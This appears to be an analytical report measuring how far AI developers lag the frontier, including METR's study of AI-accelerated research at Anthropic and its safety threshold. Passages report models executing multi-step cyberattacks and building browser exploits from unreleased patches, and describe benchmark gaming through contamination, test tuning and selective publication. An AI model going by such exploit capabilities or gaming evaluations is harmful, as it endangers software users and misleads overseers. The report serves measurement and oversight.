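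Revisions to the index can also change how long each developer is counted as leading. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in the July version of the data and 0.8 points above it in the September version. That change alone moved 84 days in first place from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's dominance of the public record up to mid-2026 is a solid result, but the shares of the other two developers are uncertain.

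### How staggered releases smooth the frontier

Suppose every developer releases a model every six months, and each model scores seven points higher than that developer's last. If one developer leads alone, the frontier rises in steps of seven points. If four equal developers release at evenly spaced times, they set a new record about every six weeks, each 1.75 points above the last. The frontier rises by 14 points a year in both cases, and each developer's own scores still rise in steps of seven points.

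This depends on the releases being staggered. If all four developers released in the same week, the frontier would again rise in steps of seven, even though no developer was ahead of any other.

The followers also have to be close enough. In the next table, one developer leads and the other three trail it by the same amount, with the same evenly spaced releases.

| How far behind the three followers are | Records per six months | Steps in the frontier |
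|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 |
| 2 points (1.7 months) | 3 | 1.5, 1.75, 3.75 |
| 4 points (3.4 months) | 2 | 1.25, 5.75 |
| 5.25 points or more (4.5 months) | 1 | 7 |

Developers more than four and a half months behind the frontier have no effect on it, so a chart of records would look the same whether there were three of them or thirty.

More competition, like more frequent releases, can look like a small burst of progress. On average, a lone leader's public score is 3.5 points below the score of the best model it could release. With four equal developers, the gap is 0.9 points. Going from one developer to four therefore raises the average public record by 2.6 points, or more than two months of progress, without anyone's models improving faster.

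A single developer can get the same smoothing by releasing more often, and this seems to be mostly what happened between 2024 and mid-2026. If we keep only OpenAI's models in the September data, the record is never more than 2.8 points lower, and it is that much lower for only 23 days. Removing OpenAI's models instead lowers the record by up to 7.5 points since the start of 2024. These figures don't show what would have happened without OpenAI, since other developers would have had less to copy and perhaps less reason to hurry. But they suggest that OpenAI's rivals did little to smooth the public record in those years.

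### Measuring a lag

Lags have the advantage that they survive any rescaling of the index that keeps the models in order. Here is how long it took for any rival to match some of OpenAI's records:

| OpenAI model | ECI | Release | First rival to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
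| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

The median lag across OpenAI's thirteen records was 104 days. The last two lags in the table come from a single release by Anthropic, so the shorter lags at the bottom may not be a trend.

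Tiny differences in score can change a lag by months. xAI's Grok 4 came out 84 days after o3 and scored 146.9, just 0.15 points below o3. If it had scored slightly higher, the lag for o3 would have been 84 days instead of 216.

Lags also depend on when one measures them. The lags above run until a rival catches up. One can also measure a developer's lag on any given day, as the time since the frontier passed its best model. This lag grows by a day every day until the developer releases something better. The next table gives both lags for the ten leading developers in the September data.

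| Developer | Best model | ECI | Months behind at release | Months behind on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
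| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

Google's position shows how much a lag can reflect release policy. Between February and September 2026, every Gemini model added to the index was from Flash or Flash-Lite, the company's smaller and cheaper lines. On 12 October, Google's best public score was still 157, a level the frontier had passed more than seven months earlier. The next day Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166, cutting its lag to about six weeks. Public data from the summer could not have shown whether Google had fallen behind or was just between releases of large models.

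### The gap between first and tenth

On 1 September 2026, the tenth-placed developer was 12.3 points behind the first. A year earlier, Microsoft was tenth, 19.0 points behind OpenAI in first place. At a rate of progress of 14 points a year, the lag fell from 16 months to ten and a half.

Some of the fall may come from missing scores. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in August 2025 but has no ECI score because it has too few benchmark results. Its successor, released eight weeks later, scored 141. If GLM-4.5 had scored above 133, Meta would have ranked tenth instead of Microsoft, and the 2025 gap would have been 17.0 points.

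Over the same year, the gap between first and third widened slightly, from 4.2 points to 5.2, so developers further down the list caught up with one another more than with the leaders. By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other, and the next six developers spanned just over two points, about four to five points lower.

A leaderboard of models can hide this pattern. The gap between the best and tenth-best models barely changed, from 5.6 points in 2025 to 5.4 in 2026. But eight of the top ten models in 2026 came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the gap mostly reflects how many strong versions those two companies offered.

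Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds much more convergence at the top. It uses Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, and under the usual formula a model that is $d$ points ahead should win this share of votes:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The top four developers in March 2026 were Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). The gap between first and fourth place was 22 points, down from about 97 a year earlier. The leader's expected share of votes against the fourth-placed developer fell from 64% to 53%. In early 2023 OpenAI's lead over Google was 205 points, enough to win about 76% of votes.

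On the ECI, OpenAI was first among the same four developers in the same month instead of fourth, and the four were spread over 6.5 points, or five and a half months of progress. Using OpenAI's ordinary GPT-5.4 instead of the more expensive pro version reduces the spread to 4.4 points but leaves OpenAI first. The two measures probably differ partly because many questions people type into Arena are too easy to separate strong models. Arena also measures which answer people prefer, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that some developers' ratings partly reflect adaptation to the site. Companies can test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best one.

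Percentage differences between such ratings mean little. Stanford HAI gives the US lead over China as 2.7%, which is 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464. Adding 1,000 to every rating would turn the 2.7% into 1.6% without changing any predicted vote. A 39-point lead means that the best US model should win about 56% of votes against the best Chinese one.

### The ranking in autumn 2026

In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first on the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 passed both on 9 November.

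| Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

Anthropic's clear lead lasted only about a week, until GPT-6.2 Astra drew level.

Some rankings in the table are more certain than others. Bogaart and colleagues give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5. The probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 is 99%, although only three points separate them. In the September data, the interval around a single frontier score was about six points wide, so checking only for overlapping intervals would have made the second comparison look like a tie too. If a change of lead required 95% confidence, Astra and Opus 5.5 would share first place in October and Fable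 5.1 would not.

A developer's lag in months can be measured in two ways, which give very different results here. On 9 November, Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind Fable 5.2, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. But the frontier had first passed Argon's score of 166 in early September, so Google was only about two months behind by date. The figures differ because the frontier rose much faster that autumn than its old trend. The gap in points is probably the better guide to when Google will match Fable 5.2, unless Google's own progress has also sped up.

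### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the frontier since January, with an average gap of eight points. Its estimates for January 2023 to October 2025 were three months and seven points.

Epoch AI estimated the four-month lag by finding, for each day, the best open-weight model available and the most recent record-holder that was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. It counted the open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if that model scored higher than the record-holder in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher score outright increases the lag to six months.

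Under the 5% rule, having less evidence about open-weight models can make their lag look shorter. A model with few test results has a very uncertain score, so it scores higher than a stronger model in more of the recalculations. The six-month figure doesn't have this bias, but it is more sensitive to small errors in the scores.

Epoch AI gives two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising public scores. And the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

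The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the first of these reasons on DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) used benchmarks it had chosen in advance, including two private ones, and found the model similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. It trailed Opus 4.6 by more on the private tests, scoring 44% against 60% on translating software tools between programming languages and 46% against 63% on abstract puzzles.

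The ECI supports CAISI here. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 in the September data, and GPT-5 had been the first model to pass that level, eight and a half months earlier. A developer's choice of benchmarks can apparently hide a lag of half a year.

An older study by Epoch AI found that Chinese models as a group had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was the time it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. The study treated scores within one point of each other as equal. Without that allowance, the September data give an average lag of 6.3 months, measured daily from January to August 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 9.4 months. The lag therefore seems to have changed little, and apparent catching up or falling behind in a given month often reflects only the time since the last release.

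Chinese models are not always open-weight, although people often treat the two categories as the same. They were nearly the same when Epoch AI compared the countries, but the best Chinese model from May to July 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, was available only through Alibaba's own service.

Some short lags may come from copying, including distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), so a short lag doesn't prove that a follower can innovate as fast as the leader.

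### The same developer at several distances

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how much a lag depends on the task. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the US lead, but on the ECI it was 4.4 months behind.

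Kimi K3 was much weaker in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, it never managed to run its own code inside the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. A five-point gap on a general index can therefore accompany a much larger gap on a particular kind of task.

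Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model in these cyber tests. The previous leader was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI had also judged well below the strongest closed US models. UK AISI estimated its lag in two ways in July.

| Cyber test | What it measures | Closed models that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks, five attempts each | Separate skills, such as finding a flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
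| Simulated networks | Whole attacks with many steps | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* concludes that the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months by which open-weight models trailed in the institute's 2025 tests. But the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had only caught up with models from before the jump in cyber skills that came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A follower's lag can therefore look short until it has to match the leader's latest jump.

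The next open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October. That placed it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), a lag of six to seven months. The gap had not closed further since July, although the two organisations use different tests. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171, which was 11 points above GLM-5.3.

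How far a model lags behind the leaders is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Someone defending a browser needs to know when freely available models can do this, and an unchanged lag of six months only means that they will be able to six months after the leaders.

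The gap between closed and open-weight models can be larger in ordinary work than in benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, the best closed models did fairly well on coding and data analysis but failed on tasks that needed broader judgement. The open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

### When two developers reach the same result

Near-simultaneous discoveries are another sign of spread. Unlike rankings, they can involve models that nobody outside the company can test. The clearest case came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic then posted its own and said that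 an internal Claude model had discovered the core algorithm on 16 October.

The earlier date matters because announcements bunch together more than discoveries do. A team that is nearly finished has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does. Anthropic's model found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI published, so its result can't have come from the published proof. The two companies' best public models were also level on the ECI that month, so the case is consistent with the ranking.

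Rumours are harder to rule out, and they played a part in an earlier case. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had reached a proof at nearly the same time. But *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September because its researchers had heard that two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, had been solved. OpenAI then spent millions of dollars running about 10,000 agents on the remaining problems.

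OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using the pair's proofs or prompts, Scientific American (2026) reported. Even if that is right, knowing that a problem has probably just become solvable helps a company decide where to use its computing power. OpenAI's proof is good evidence that its model could solve the problem, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have solved it that month without the rumour.

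Buckmaster and Alpöge worked together privately and used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so their proof can't be credited to one developer and is poor evidence that Anthropic alone had reached OpenAI's level. Hall described a cryptography problem for which two AI-assisted proofs appeared. Those proofs may be similarly hard to credit to particular developers, since researchers at different institutions can use the same few models.

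Coincidences like these are also better evidence about the developers involved than about the others. If Google or Moonshot has no proof of a theorem, its models may be too weak to find one, or it may never have tried.

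## Data from inside one developer: METR's study of Anthropic

Developers often use their best models for weeks or months before anyone outside can test them, and some models are never released. Charts of public releases omit those models and date the rest by their release, so they partly reflect companies' decisions about when to release.

Suppose a developer's staff get a new model every three months, and each scores four points more than the last.

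| Model | Score | Staff get it | Public gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Month 0 | Month 3 |
| B | 104 | Month 3 | Month 8 |
| C | 108 | Month 6 | Never |
| D | 112 | Month 9 | Month 10 |

Inside the company, progress is steady at 16 points a year. The public sees a gain of four points in five months and then eight points in two months, which looks like a fivefold acceleration.

A growing release delay can instead hide an acceleration. Suppose the internal rate doubles to 32 points a year, while the delay before release grows from one month to seven over the same year. The public then receives that year's 32 points over 18 months, or about 21 points a year, so the doubling looks like an increase of a third. In general, if the delay grows by $g$ months every month, the public rate is the internal rate divided by $1 + g$.

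For Claude Mythos 5.2, the delay was at least 47 days. METR (2026) published its evaluation of the model on 9 November, but its observations date from 23 September. METR already considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. At 29 points a year, 47 days of progress amounts to almost four points, most of the five-point gain that set the public record in November.

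### What METR was allowed to see

METR's November 2026 study examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR recorded the day each model became available to most of the company's employees. These internal dates put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for headcount and AI use, and the computing power used for each part of training. Anthropic also showed them measurements from pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) and reinforcement learning, and its forecasts for a future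 model. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves for this study.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. It said it withheld this evidence because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

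Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

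### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this overall judgement partly on the redacted evidence. The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
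|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis, from October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

A ratio of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The interval around it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions about the tasks' relative difficulty.

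Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is an example of the problem of unequal intervals. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the scores are least certain for the newest models, which have the most influence on the later slope.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so including those developers would distort the comparison. In that case, 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

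The baseline may also contribute to the difference. It starts in March 2024, and OpenAI introduced reasoning models that September, so the period already includes fast progress by other developers. But METR noted that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make its later progress look more unusual than it was.

### One step or a steeper slope

Based on released models alone, Anthropic's progress can be described more simply as one step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it. Anthropic's released Mythos models improved at a rate of only about 12 AECI points a year from April to September 2026, and in September the company judged that its trend had shifted up once.

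As with the slope ratios for Mythos Preview, a single step can produce much of the measured acceleration. If Anthropic had stayed five months ahead of its old trend until October 2026, a year after the break, a line drawn from the break to its newest model would be $1 + 5/12$, or about 1.4, times as steep as before. A line fitted to all the models from that year could be about 1.6 times as steep if they were evenly spaced and the step came in the middle of the year.

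Anthropic's own earlier estimates were similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Adding the recent internal models raised the figure to 1.9. By the same formula, a ratio of 1.9 after a year requires the newest model to be nearly eleven months ahead of the old trend, which a five-month step followed by progress at the old rate can't produce.

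The internal models therefore make a lasting change of slope more plausible, but there are only a few of them. METR's chart labels them by number, with Mythos 5.2 as "Model 3 Early". *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) notes that Model 2 and Model 3 Early have the same dates as public models, and infers that each is a different checkpoint of the public model that shares its date. If so, they are not independent evidence that later generations improved faster.

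dprkay also refitted the chart, leaving out the mid-sized Sonnet models. A step at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, raised the ratio to 1.69. METR's data are thus hard to explain with a step alone, but they are compatible with a step plus a smaller acceleration than 1.9.

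### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

METR was confident that the acceleration had not come from faster growth in training compute, which is the clearest published support for the idea that AI contributed to it. Interviews also suggested how AI could have helped. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, whereas AI now let them try far more. But trying more ideas speeds up progress only if enough of them work.

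Hiring is harder to rule out. One interviewee named it as probably the biggest factor, and another counted it among the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it was not AI. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are also redacted, so outsiders can't tell how well they answer these objections.

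The 80% figure also needs a rule for dividing a speed-up between causes. If the causes add, 80% of a doubling leaves a speed-up of 1.8 from AI. If they multiply, AI's part is

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use an AI speed-up of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. METR's result therefore greatly surprised a group known for expecting fast progress.

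Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji reactions, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, for its wording, and for counting a missing answer as a negative one.

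Cotra explains why doubling the speed of progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to be about four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because good ideas get harder to find as a field moves faster.

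The simple power law from the discussion of Mythos Preview lets us compare her figure with Anthropic's and Ryan Greenblatt's spring estimates. The last column shows the result if the staff's answer of 12 times is accurate.

| Source of the assumption | Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.6 times as fast |
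| Cotra | About 10 times | 2.1 times as fast |
| Greenblatt | Less than 6 times | 2.7 times as fast |

The staff's answer fits METR's estimate under Cotra's assumptions, but it would also fit most other results that METR considered plausible. Better polls would provide stronger evidence. Anthropic also has objective data, but they measure something narrower, which is how much code its engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

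AI still contributed mainly by assisting researchers. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The details behind that finding are redacted.

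### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the April version of the rule, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automated research. METR's 80% estimate would meet that condition even if the true figure were much lower, but establishing that progress has doubled is harder.

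In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

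In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. An early-warning threshold is less useful if the public learns almost four months later that it may have been crossed.

Anthropic said in its stock-market filing of early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra argued, based on METR's report, that the company had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an updated filing that it had met the threshold.

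Her reading is reasonable, because the rule covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. The AECI data alone would not settle the question. The later slope on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies a baseline of about 15 points a year. The current policy's baseline is the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. If that rate was 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6.

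### What this says about other developers

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation for Anthropic's speed-up that doesn't depend on AI assistance. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning may have produced its speed-up later at Anthropic. On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's later speed-up put it at the frontier.

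This would help explain why the acceleration is smaller when METR includes every developer, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. The industry's earlier change is well documented. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024 and the April break in the ECI. The disagreement is about what kept progress fast a year later, and the public evidence can't settle that. If Anthropic's slope keeps getting steeper, a single delayed change will become a less convincing explanation.

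OpenAI's internal data provide a partial check on nostalgebraist's account, which gives no reason for OpenAI to speed up again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed set of code from the company's codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss for which lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

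OpenAI measured these models before the training that teaches them to reason, so a delayed effect of reasoning training is an unlikely explanation. But faster growth in training compute could also lower the loss, and the result doesn't show how much AI assistance contributed. The data also can't be compared directly with METR's 1.9, because a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls needn't mean a sevenfold change in how fast models become more capable, and because the chart dates OpenAI's models by release.

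METR's study is therefore good evidence that a developer can speed up more than its public models suggest, but it can't show how far ahead Anthropic is or whether most developers have sped up too. Both leading companies had stronger models in September than the public could use. OpenAI described one on 8 September, and METR had assessed Mythos 5.2 by 23 September. Measuring the lag between the companies would require the dates when each gave its staff access to its models. If both gave staff equally good models on the same day and released them 47 days later, comparing one company's internal date with the other's release date would wrongly put the first company 47 days ahead.

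## Attributing a gain to a cause and to a developer

Even with inside access, METR could only guess how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI assistance. For most models, outsiders have just a score and a release date. They first have to work out whether the model improved or only the test conditions changed, and then what produced any gain and who deserves credit.

### Gains that come from the test

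Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable because its problems and their fixes come from public software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. When genuine progress is that slow, a model that has memorised a few dozen solutions can appear to be a large advance.

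The usual check for memorisation is to ask fresh questions. Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, is nearly ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it. Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen of Epoch AI therefore had models play both the original and its sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra, playing at the hardest settings, won 17% of its games in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but human results allow a rough correction. Top players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so their odds of winning are 3.4 times as high in the sequel. If Astra's odds had risen by the same factor, it would have won 41% of its games in the sequel. It fell only six points short, so memorised advice probably doesn't explain most of its success, although people have also had less practice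 at the sequel.

Developers can also tune a model to a known benchmark by training it on similar material, without using the actual questions. The model then gets better at the test, but not necessarily at the work the test is meant to represent. METR asked software maintainers to judge fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and its *Notes* reports that they would have rejected about half. Tuning may not be the whole reason, because code can pass a test and still be badly written. Private benchmarks are a better check for tuning than fresh questions of the same type. They were part of the reason CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier instead of two.

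A change of harness can raise a score without any change to the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Both effects are larger than the record's six-point rise over half a year. Even on GPQA Diamond, where models just answer science questions, one model scored anywhere from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

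Running every model in the same harness removes this effect, but it can understate what a model achieves in a product built around that model. A better harness can therefore produce a real jump for users even when the model stays the same. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to measure the frontier.

Larger inference budgets have a similar effect. In one track of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model more efficiently, contestants try to reach a fixed quality in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI infrastructure company, gave AI agents this task with a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600, so an agent that got down to 2,945 would have closed half the gap.

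| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed at best | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

Fable 5's best result is 28 points above Opus 5's, but after one day the gap was only five points. Opus 4.8 was behind Sol after one day but finished ahead. Comparing results at equal cost would be even fairer than comparing them after equal time, because an hour of one model's time can cost much more than an hour of another's.

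Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good, and the difference between their scores varies randomly across 20 benchmarks with a standard deviation of three points. If one developer publishes only the ten benchmarks on which its model did best relative to the other, that model will appear about 2.3 points ahead on average, even though every published number is correct.

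Developers' published scores seem mostly correct. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, using one model per developer. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch AI measured 84.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Mistral reported 48.6% for a model that got 51.3% in Epoch AI's test. But this comparison can't detect results that a developer never published. An outside tester can avoid this problem by choosing the benchmarks before seeing any scores, as CAISI did.

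The benchmarks also need checking, since flawed questions can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one, as Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* explains. Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks for such problems. Of the eight it reported on in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Splitting a gain into compute, time and developer

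Once a gain looks real, an analyst can try to divide it among possible causes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted this equation:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c\log_{10}c + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

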